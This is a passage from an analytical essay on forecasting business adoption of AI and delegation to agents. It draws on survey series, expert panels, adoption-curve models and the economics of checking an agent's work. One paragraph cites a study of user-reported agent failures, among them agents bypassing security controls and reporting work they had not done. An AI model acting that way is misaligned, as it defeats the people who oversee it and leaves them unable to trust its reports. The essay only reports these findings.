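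Neither curve fits the series closely. The share rose by 2.5 points between November and mid-April and by 4.8 points between mid-April and early October. Under the higher ceiling of 50%, we would expect growth to speed up until the share reaches 25% of firms and then slow, which should start about now. But the acceleration was larger than either curve allows, so something else, such as better products or chance, may explain it.

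The choice of ceiling hardly affects forecasts a few months ahead. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms answering the Bureau's AI supplement around the turn of the year expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. The July 2026 rounds found 21.5% and 21.8%. An S-curve or a straight line would have predicted those figures about as well. Forecasts based on the two ceilings don't differ by three points until the end of 2027, and even then the survey could distinguish between them only if its question stayed the same.

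### Why the ceiling is so hard to learn

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that a better statistical method would not remove this difficulty. To estimate the final number of adopters, N, without systematic bias, a forecaster must first observe a number of adoptions that grows with N to the power of two-thirds. If a million firms eventually adopt, that means around 10,000 adoptions.

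Although 10,000 is only 1% of a million, a product that spreads mainly by imitation grows almost exponentially at first, so getting from one adopter to 10,000 takes two-thirds as long as getting from one to a million. The forecaster therefore has to wait until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak of new adoptions. The rate of imitation is easy to learn early. This matches the Census example, where adoption is clearly growing but nobody can tell where it will stop.

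Baek and colleagues tested the result on Amazon products, using reviews as a stand-in for sales, and found that errors in the estimated ceiling shrank about as their theorem predicts. They also studied flu seasons with a related model from epidemiology. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of its size were still off by more than 50%. When they gave the model the true size of the population at risk, almost 90% of forecasts at that point were within 50%.

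American firms passed the 1% mark long ago, so the theorem does not rule out a good forecast of their AI use. But the theorem assumes an exact record of every adoption, the correct formula and a fixed ceiling. The Census Bureau surveys only a sample of firms and keeps changing its question, and the ceiling for AI use may not be fixed.

The proof applies to forecasters who use only the series itself, so outside information can help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Baek and colleagues took the ceiling from regions where infections had peaked and applied it to similar regions where they had not, which improved their forecasts considerably. Using the same method for AI would require an industry or country where adoption has levelled off, and in 2026 those are hard to find.

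In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), the Bass model's forecasts of household solar adoption in later quarters were off by 47% on average. The paper attributes this error to fitting the model before the data showed an S-shape. A model of how households weigh the cost of panels against future benefits was off by 16%. Forecasters of agent adoption may likewise learn more from why individual firms do or don't delegate than from how many have delegated so far.

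### Moving questions and moving products

Forecasts from the Census series can differ widely depending on which version of the survey question they use, even if they assume the same ceiling. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts adoption under the old, narrower question at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. A logistic curve through those points with a 100% ceiling grows at almost the same pace as the curve from the new question, about 0.5 a year. But it starts lower, so it reaches about 60% by the end of 2030, compared with 73% for the new question. A forecaster who mistakenly joined the 3.7% from the old question to the 24.6% from the new one would get about 86%, by counting the change of wording as growth.

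The October 2026 switch to "Super Intelligence" seems to have disrupted the figures less so far. The first two rounds with the new name gave 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the 24.6% before the switch.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as adoption. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). On that measure, adoption has already passed the 50% ceiling that still fits the Census data.

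A third choice is the shape of the curve. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) uses a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then slows as it nears the ceiling. Among the technologies the paper compares, language models have the highest growth rate. A Gompertz curve through the same two Census points, with a 100% ceiling, gives about 62% adoption at the end of 2030, eleven percentage points below the logistic curve. The data so far don't favour either shape.

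Bass's method suits a product that stays roughly the same while it spreads. A colour television bought in 1970 did the same job as one bought in 1965. AI systems in 2026 can do things that those of 2023 could not, so a firm that had no use for AI in 2023 may have one now. Each wave of a technology creates new uses before the last wave has finished spreading, as happened with electricity and computers, so a curve with a fixed ceiling underestimates adoption. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls this error "low ceiling bias".

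The AITG paper replaces the single curve with the sum of three logistic curves. On an index that runs to 10, older machine learning contributes up to 4.0, generative and agentic AI up to 3.5, and a future wave of more autonomous systems up to 2.5. This looks more realistic, but forecasters must guess three ceilings instead of one, and the third is for products that have barely begun to spread. In marketing, Norton and Bass published a similar model for successive generations of a product in 1987. It works best when there are several past generations to learn from.

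Newer attempts to fit adoption curves to AI have the same problem. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds surprisingly few quantitative models of how AI spreads. Its examples include a Bass model of AI patents and an epidemic-style model of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Another study it cites found AI spreading 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks, but covered only one American university.

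The best-documented attempt at an adoption curve for agents, *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), fits a logistic curve to McKinsey's surveys of AI use in companies from 2017 to 2025 and gets a growth rate of 0.25 a year. The fit is poor because use did not follow a clean S-curve in those years. A second fit, to the share of job adverts on Indeed that mention AI, gives 0.13 and is also poor. The paper then uses 0.85 for agents, a value chosen to lie between the growth rates of AI in general and of the fastest-spreading business software.

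The choice of growth rate determines most of the forecast. A logistic curve takes about 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at a growth rate of 0.25 per year, and about five years at 0.85. Choosing the rate by judgement is reasonable when there is no long data series on agent adoption, but the resulting forecast is still expert opinion, and readers should weigh it as such.

### Curves that can fall

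An S-curve never goes down, yet people often try a new product and drop it. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a curve for AI agents that allows for this. It adds together people who come for the novelty and people who stay because the agent is useful:

A(t) = N₀ × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

At launch, N₀ people try the agent out of curiosity, then lose interest at rate α. Useful adoption starts at zero and grows at rate β towards its ceiling, U. If people lose interest faster than others find lasting uses (α is larger than β, and αN₀ is larger than βU), total use falls to a trough and then recovers. The trough comes at time ln(αN₀ / βU) / (α − β).

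They define the ceiling, U, as the share of tasks for which the agent is worth using after the user accounts for losses from its failures, the time spent waiting for it and checking it, and the bother of switching between programs. An agent that misdirects one payment in 500 may not be worth using for supplier payments, while one that misdirects one in 50,000 may be. So in this model the ceiling rises as agents become more reliable, an effect that a fixed ceiling misses.

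The evidence for the trough is weak. The only adoption data Alpay and Alpay publish is a series of 21 daily values they made up as an illustration. It rises from 1.10 to 1.95 in three days, slips to 1.75 by day five and then climbs to 3.41. In their statistical tests, the novelty curve did better than the logistic curve and the Bass model, which is unsurprising because neither of those can fall. A logistic curve with a temporary dip added did about as well as theirs (p = 0.11). Their own curve doesn't quite fit the data, because it can change direction only once and the series changes direction twice.

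Synthetic data can show that a method would detect a dip of a certain size if one existed, but not that users of agents behave this way.

Alpay and Alpay also report on a document-analysis tool that 1,200 office workers at an unnamed Fortune 500 company used over 18 months. They estimate that the trough in use came at week 18.3, with a depth of 7.8%, but they neither publish the data nor name its source. These estimates also conflict with their own formula. With the values they report for N₀, α, U and β, the formula puts the trough at week five, after use has fallen only from 22.5 to 22.3.

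The idea that adoption can dip and then recover is still sensible. *Toward a new AI winter?* models adoption spreading through a network, and its model produces repeated booms and busts. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model with an extra term for adopters who stop. A real dip would make forecasting harder because it looks like a ceiling early on. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the Census figures for large firms in September 2025, during an apparent dip, might well have concluded that these firms' AI use was levelling off, but it grew strongly in 2026.

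### From using AI to delegating tasks

Even a perfect forecast of how many firms use AI would be little help in predicting how much they delegate. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) distinguishes four nested layers, from outermost to innermost: what AI can do, what companies make available, what workers use, and what work they commit to AI. Census questions measure the third layer, so an adoption curve fitted to the answers forecasts use rather than delegation.

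The paper tries to measure the innermost layer directly, using descriptions of agents that people publish on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each description includes the agent's goal, procedure and tools. Writing one is better evidence of delegation than a chat log, because the writer has decided to make the agent part of how a task gets done. The paper links these descriptions to the tasks in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. This method misses most workers in occupations such as bookkeeping, because they don't publish on GitHub.

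How many people use AI and how intensively they use it can also change at different speeds. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports polls in which the share of American registered voters using AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in early summer 2025 to 38.9% in November. Yet people seem to have used it more intensively, and the time users of Google's Gemini spent in its app more than doubled between March and November. Hardly any of this use was delegation. In Epoch AI's own poll, 58% of users had looked up information in the past week and 32% had asked for help with writing. Epoch AI concluded that most people treat AI as a search engine and writing aid, not as an agent.

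*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the shift to agents was nearly four times as large among business customers as among people on personal plans, and larger still among OpenAI's own staff. The share of users who gave Codex tasks that would take an experienced person more than a day was also rising. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies of delegating consequential decisions measure intentions or self-reported use, which don't yet establish that such delegation is widespread.

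A forecast of delegation therefore needs at least three numbers:

share of consequential tasks delegated = share using AI × share of users who delegate × share of their consequential tasks that they delegate

The product is exact if each share is measured in consequential tasks, so that a firm with a thousand supplier payments counts for more than a firm with ten. If every firm counts equally, the product is approximate and probably too low, because large firms use AI more.

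Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of firms use AI, 20% of those delegate to agents, and the firms that delegate hand over 10% of their consequential tasks. Agents then complete 0.5% of all consequential tasks. If only AI use doubles, the figure rises to 1%. If all three shares double, it rises to 4%, eight times as high. Even if each share climbs smoothly, their product may stay close to zero for years and then rise steeply, so a slow start in delegation is weak evidence that it will stay slow.

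Little is known about the ceiling on the last share. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had AI models rate tasks in occupations around the world. It estimated that people could delegate to agents, at least in part, tasks that take up 35.2% of working time, but could fully delegate only 2.5%. Most of the fully delegable tasks take a person about twelve minutes. The share that could be at least partly delegated was 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, because more people in low-income countries do physical work.

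These ratings cover all work, not just consequential tasks, and they depend on the models' estimates of what agents can do. But they suggest how low the ceiling on delegation could be. If firms could fully delegate only 2.5% of their consequential tasks, people would still approve the other 97.5% even if everyone used AI and delegated to it. The 2.5% should rise as agents improve, but nobody has tracked it for long enough to fit a curve.

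The two forecasts for 2030 from the Census series, 47% and 73%, differ by a factor of about 1.6. If between 20% and 60% of users delegate by then, and they hand over between 5% and 30% of their consequential tasks, the share of consequential tasks that agents complete alone would be between 0.5% and 13%. The ranges for delegation are guesses, but plausible ones. Resolving the disagreement about the ceiling on AI use would narrow the result only slightly, because most of the uncertainty is about how many users delegate and how much they hand over.

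## Published forecasts of AI adoption and how they have fared

Other forecasts come from surveys instead of fitted curves. Researchers have asked experts how far AI will spread and firms about their own plans. Most of these forecasts are for 2027 or later, so nobody can score them yet, but the dates for some have passed.

### A panel of experts on AI at work

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly every month since June 2025. The panel's 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

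Each question has a rule for determining the answer later. On many questions, panel members give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates and explain their reasoning. The headline forecast is the median of the experts' 50th percentile estimates.

In 2025, the institute asked the panel what share of American work hours generative AI would assist. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the results. The typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that the 2030 share would be below 9%. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%.

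The answers will come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, or from a similar study. The economists ask workers on how many days they used generative AI and for how long. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, they combine the replies with hours worked to get lower and upper bounds on the share of work hours in which people used AI. For example, a worker who used AI for 15 to 59 minutes on each of three days in a 40-hour week had help for between 1.9% and 7.4% of her hours. For all workers in November 2024, the bounds were 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

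The panel saw a different number. The institute showed it a starting value of 2%, taken from an earlier version of the economists' paper. So an expert who forecast 4% for 2025 was predicting that the share would double, when on the revised figures it had reached 4% before the panel existed. The certification company AI CERTs gives the survey's result for August 2025 as 5.7%. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

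The forecast for 2025 was therefore too low, mostly because its starting value was wrong. The experts overestimated growth. They expected the share to double by 2025, but by mid-2026 it had risen by only 54%.

The forecast of 8% for 2027 looks about right. A straight line through the figures for November 2024 and mid-2026 reaches 8.6% at the end of 2027, and a line starting from August 2025, after which growth was slower, reaches 7.6%. The forecast of 18% for 2030 is more doubtful. The same lines reach 13% and 10% by the end of that year, while growth at a constant percentage rate since 2024 would give 23%. The experts will be right about 2030 only if the annual increase gets larger, as it would early in an S-curve.

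Most of the growth so far has come from new users. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period, an increase of 39%. Hours of assistance per user therefore rose by only about a tenth.

Deeper delegation could even lower this measure. If the bookkeeper at the furniture maker asks a chatbot to check an invoice and then pays it herself, AI has assisted some of her working time. An agent that pays the invoice overnight assists none of her working hours, although she has delegated far more to it.

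The institute's published highlights from two later rounds contain no forecast of how much people will delegate to agents. They do forecast what AI will be able to do, and AI exceeded some of these forecasts almost at once. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed.

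In the survey round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

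So the same panel has underestimated what AI can do and, once its wrong starting value is corrected for, overestimated how quickly workers would adopt it. The evidence comes from a handful of questions, but it is a reason to doubt any forecast of delegation derived from a forecast of capability.

### What firms expected of themselves

The Census Bureau's survey asks American firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so researchers can compare each forecast with what happened. Highfill and Samuels (2026) at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis did this for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate.

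The trade publication TechInformed gives some of their figures. The table below adds others from the 2024 U.S. Census Bureau working paper *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, the Federal Reserve (2026) and the Census Bureau's summary of its survey.

| When firms answered | What they expected within about six months | What happened | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI to grow by over a quarter | It grew by 14% | TechInformed |
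| Winter of 2023–24 | About 6.6% | About 5.7% | *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | In line with expectations | Federal Reserve |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% | TechInformed |
| Early spring of 2026 | At most 23% | 24.6% | U.S. Census Bureau |

The first three rows use the Bureau's old, narrower question. The 5.7% is an estimate, based on the Federal Reserve's report that use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the question changed in November 2025. The 24.6% dates from early October 2026.

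Firms were predicting small changes, so errors of a point or two were large by comparison. In the winter of 2023–24, when 5.4% of firms used AI, firms expected a rise of 1.2 points, but use rose by only about a quarter of that. In spring 2026, their forecasts were too low. The forecasts for late 2025 also masked larger errors in some sectors, as finance and professional services firms still underestimated how much their own use would grow.

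Highfill and Samuels think the improvement may show that firms are learning to judge where AI is useful, though they want a longer series before they are sure. The improvement could also come from individual mistakes cancelling out, because the scores cover all firms together. If ten firms that planned to start using AI never did, and ten others started without having planned to, the total would be exactly right even though twenty forecasts were wrong.

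Firms' plans contain information that past use does not. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025. During those months, a forecaster looking only at past use would have missed the coming acceleration. But the Bureau asks firms about their expected use only six months ahead.

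*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent said their firms already used AI, and 75% expected their firms to use it over the next three years. That six-point rise looks too small, because in the UK, the only one of the four countries with an earlier survey round, the share had risen from 61% to 71% in about nine months.

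The executives may yet turn out to be right, because a measure that counts any use of AI has little room to grow once it passes 70%. Executives surveyed between May and July 2026, when the survey now covered seven countries, also expected little change. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, on net only 4% of firms expected to move from using no AI to using some over three years. Firms in most countries even expected to use less generative AI. That is hard to take literally, and executives may tick fewer boxes for tools they might use than for tools they already have.

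Yotzov and colleagues trust executives partly because executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead have been accurate. But managers have had decades of practice at forecasting sales, and their views on AI are still changing. Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years, and by the turn of the year they expected a cut of 1.4%.

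Executives expect AI to become more important to the firms that already use it. They estimated that it had raised productivity by about 0.3% over the past three years, though 89% reported no effect, and they predicted a further 1.4% over the next three. Gains that large would require firms to use AI much more heavily, but not necessarily to delegate to it.

### Forecasts from companies with something to sell

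The market research firm IDC forecasts tenfold growth in the use of agents by 2027. Gartner, a rival, predicts that firms will cancel about 40% of their agent projects by the end of that year. Both companies sell advice to firms that buy and sell technology, and both forecasts give those clients a reason to pay for help, either with adopting agents or with avoiding failure.

The two predictions are compatible. If firms dropped 40 of every 100 projects and started no new ones, the surviving 60 would have to grow about seventeenfold to produce IDC's total. New projects would reduce the growth required. Neither deadline has passed, and outsiders will find both forecasts hard to check because the main official surveys of business AI use don't count agents or cancelled projects.

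In April 2025, Microsoft, which sells agents, reported that 81% of business leaders expected agents to be "moderately or extensively integrated" into their firm's AI strategy within 12 to 18 months, according to ActivTrak, a maker of workplace monitoring software. That period ended in October 2026. Whether the leaders were right depends on what counts as integration, because a firm can include agents in its strategy without letting any of them act. The nearest official figure is still the 10% of UK adopters who told the ONS that their use of AI, of any kind, was extensive.

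### Why capability does not turn directly into adoption

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. American work hours assisted by AI grew by about a third a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, and the share of firms using AI grew by about 40% in the eleven months to October 2026. These rates are not directly comparable, because a share can't exceed 100% and task length has no such limit. Still, nobody could have predicted the growth in use from METR's trend.

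One reason is that many tasks are already within the length models can handle. A person needs a few minutes to check and pay the timber merchant's €4,800 invoice, and models could handle software tasks of that length long ago. If the length of task a model completes half the time grows from 13 hours to 27, the bookkeeper has no new reason to let it pay the invoice. She needs to know how often it pays the wrong account, which that figure doesn't measure.

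Exposure scores, which rate how much of a job AI could help with, only partly predict where workers use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), an Equitable Growth paper by the economists who run the work-hours survey, compared these scores with workers' reported use of AI. Nearly 14,000 workers were asked which of their occupation's main tasks they performed, and which of those they regularly used AI for. Some exposure scores explained about half of the variation in use between occupations and between tasks.

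The other half includes some very large gaps. Exposure scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in work with sensitive records. People also use AI less than predicted to check documents for accuracy and compliance, which is close to what the bookkeeper does with an invoice. But 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about double the rate that common scores predict. A forecast based on capability alone would have been too low for some work and too high for much of the work where mistakes have serious consequences.

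Exposure scores are even worse at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI. Among people who do similar tasks, some use it for many of them and others for none, and age, sex and education explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more, since workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Keen users probably also start earlier, so experience may not explain all of this gap. But if learning to use AI does take months, that limits how fast use can follow capability. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks that models can complete about triples in six months.

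Economists expect a similar lag for the whole economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, yet their forecasts for growth and employment stayed close to past trends. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that businesses need time to integrate new tools.

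In the survey's moderate scenario for 2030, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days, or about 40 working hours. If METR's trend continues, its figure for public models will pass 40 hours around January 2027. That would not fulfill the whole scenario, because METR's standard of success is lenient and the scenario also includes capable household robots. But the economists' view that firms will be slow to use what AI can do may be tested several years earlier than they expected.

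## Private reasons not to delegate

Firms may be slow to use AI's capabilities because delegating costs them more than it saves. Slow adoption alone is therefore not evidence of stigma, and anyone who attributes it to social norms has to show first that delegating would have saved firms more than it cost.

Some people have no use for an agent, or think they don't. Blackbox's *Are AI Agents Rewriting The Consumer Adoption Curve?* reports a survey of 1,050 fairly tech-savvy consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Of these, 72% used AI mainly to answer questions or help them think, while 29% let it act with their approval and 26% let it automate tasks in the background. Among the 84 who knew about agents but didn't use them, the main reasons were seeing no need and not knowing where to start. Neither answer points to stigma, though the group is small and people who feared embarrassment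 might also say they saw no need.

### When delegation pays

Suppose the furniture maker's bookkeeper spends an hour every Friday entering and paying the week's bills, and an agent could do the whole job. She needs 10 minutes to tell the agent what to do and 15 to check the result, so she gains 35 minutes. She has to weigh that gain against the chance that a failure gets past her check, multiplied by its cost. Delegation pays if

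time saved − time to specify − time to check > chance of failure × cost of failure

The highest failure rate she can accept is therefore 35 minutes divided by the loss from a failure, measured in minutes of her time. If the agent files bills under the wrong headings and she needs two hours to sort them out, that rate is 35/120, or 29%. If it sends the timber supplier's €4,800 to a fraudster, and an hour of her time costs the firm €48, the loss equals 100 hours of her time. The acceptable rate is then 35/6,000, about 0.6%, or one Friday in 171.

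Bookkeepers make mistakes too, so the case for delegating depends on how much more often the agent makes them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) defines a "break-even defect cost" as the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks that contain an error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

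Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some guidance on using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% were right. The tool therefore saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in under about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is an old model and the researchers deliberately chose a task it would do badly, but a consultant would have been right to refuse to use it for that task, whatever colleagues thought.

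### Why consequential tasks come last

The 15 minutes of checking should depend on the stakes. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. In Lijo's example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an existing error. Repairing the error takes 10 minutes if she finds it and 10 hours if she doesn't. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold.

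The same formula gives the checking time for an error that costs 100 hours if she misses it:

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time if a missed error costs 10 hours | Best checking time if it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| 0.1% | None | 1 minute |

An agent has to be about ten times as reliable on the more consequential task before people can spend as little time checking it.

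Checking also limits how much time better models can save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, estimates the time saved when an expert reviews each AI draft and redoes the ones that fail. According to Lijo, the experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, so even with an instant and perfect model, this process would be only 3.7 times as fast as an expert working alone.

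People can stop checking only once they have good evidence that the agent's error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that this takes 352 drafts in a row without an error if they would lose 10 hours to a missed error, and about 3,600 if they would lose 100 hours. A bookkeeper who handles 20 bills a week would need four months in the first case and three and a half years in the second, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model. A large firm might process 3,600 bills in a week, so it can learn to trust an agent much faster.

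Until that evidence is available, it makes sense to err on the side of caution. With Lijo's figures, a person who overestimates the agent's reliability tenfold loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, mostly through errors she misses. If she underestimates it tenfold, she loses only about 7 minutes in unnecessary checking. Lijo also tested the effect of overconfidence by having one AI model check financial briefs written by another. With the correct information that 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure, the reviewer caught them all. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. People may not behave like this reviewer, which had explicit costs in its instructions.

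Checking is more burdensome when a step can't be undone, because the check has to happen first. The bookkeeper can look for misfiled bills at the end of the month, but she has to check a payment before it leaves the account. If she does that every time, she is approving payments instead of delegating them.

Users who check an agent's work may be less likely to catch its more serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures that users had described on Reddit into 23 types, such as agents bypassing security controls or reporting work they had not done. They then asked 73 experienced users how serious each type was and how easy it was to notice. Users generally expected the more serious types to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates.

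People do not always wait when results are hard to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people can safely use a system they do not understand if they can verify its results, as with a mathematical proof. It contrasts this with two cases in which people went ahead without an adequate check: thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects, and the complex debt securities that banks used before the 2008 crash.

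### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

One reason people delegate anyway is that someone else would bear much of the loss from a failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the firm gains 14 and loses 12. Before counting the effort saved, delegating without checking therefore lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units and the firm's by 2.6. The worker still comes out ahead if doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The firm loses in every case the example covers, because only 30% of her effort counts against its payoff.

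In this model, the worker always does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can switch her from one to the other. Delegation can therefore jump even if social norms stay the same. Across an economy, workers would switch at different times, which would smooth the rise, but a sudden increase in delegation would still be weak evidence that social norms had changed.

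Firms try to align their workers' interests with their own by setting rules about what agents may do and who answers for them. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. An executive in that position has good reason to adopt agents slowly, even if she thinks they work well.

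Insurance can reduce the cost of a failure, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a firm's general liability policy. Another applies only to advertising injury, and the third only to a firm's products and completed work. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any system trained on data that can create text, images or code. That would include most AI agents.

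These exclusions would hardly affect the misdirected €4,800, because the furniture maker's own lost money is neither an injury nor property damage. An accountant who lets an agent pay clients' bills has more reason to worry, because some insurers also exclude AI from professional cover. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and directors' liability, and it rules out claims over almost any use of AI.

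Suppose an insurer would cover 90% of the 100-hour loss. The firm would then bear only 10 hours of it, and the acceptable failure rate in the 35-minute example would be 5.8%. If the policy excluded the loss, the acceptable rate for the same agent would be only 0.6%.

It is unclear how many firms face this change. A vice president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though she thought some might charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, may still cover some losses. But another law firm, Fenwick, reports that insurers more often exclude AI risks than expressly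 cover them. Cyber insurers are revising their policies too, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

Internal rules are a more common obstacle. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of AI between April and June 2026. Of these, 75% said governance, risk or compliance delayed AI-driven action. While 73% had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, only 61% said their firm had clearly defined who or what may make which decisions and applied this consistently. The published summary doesn't give the length of the delays, so it's unclear how much they slow adoption. IBM sells AI and consulting services to such firms.

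The same survey suggests controls can help firms delegate. IBM singled out a group of executives whose firms reported better results from AI. Of these, 96% said AI output could trigger actions without a person, compared with 40% of the others. They were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect their systems. These firms may just be better run, but being able to stop an agent quickly limits the damage from a failure.

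Slow approval can also lead people to use AI without permission. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), 33% of 1,200 business decision-makers surveyed for the software company OneTrust had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools came too slowly. In a survey of 202 AI executives by the accounting firm EY, 47% said their organisation had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment. So compliance probably delays official adoption more than actual use.

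### The wish to keep control

People sometimes turn down a system that would do better than them. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2018, they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. Algorithm aversion can lead people to reject an agent that passes the break-even test, but it isn't a social norm, because a person working alone can have it.

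Newer evidence qualifies the idea that seeing mistakes puts people off. Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than users who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. But the study recruited people who already used agents often, so it was unlikely to include anyone who had given up after a bad failure. Anthropic's records also show trust growing with experience, but they have the same weakness.

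Wharton (2026), a guide to agent adoption by the business school and the publisher Science Says, gives concerns about control 26% of the weight in people's decision to adopt AI. One example is being unable to audit the agent's process. Better records could remove that concern, which is about how hard the agent's work is to check. But some people would want to decide for themselves even with perfect records.

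Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied this wish for control in an experiment with 243 people who played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips, with a private value for each colour. The players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much their chips rose in value. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model:

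- The advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move after the player had drafted it.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

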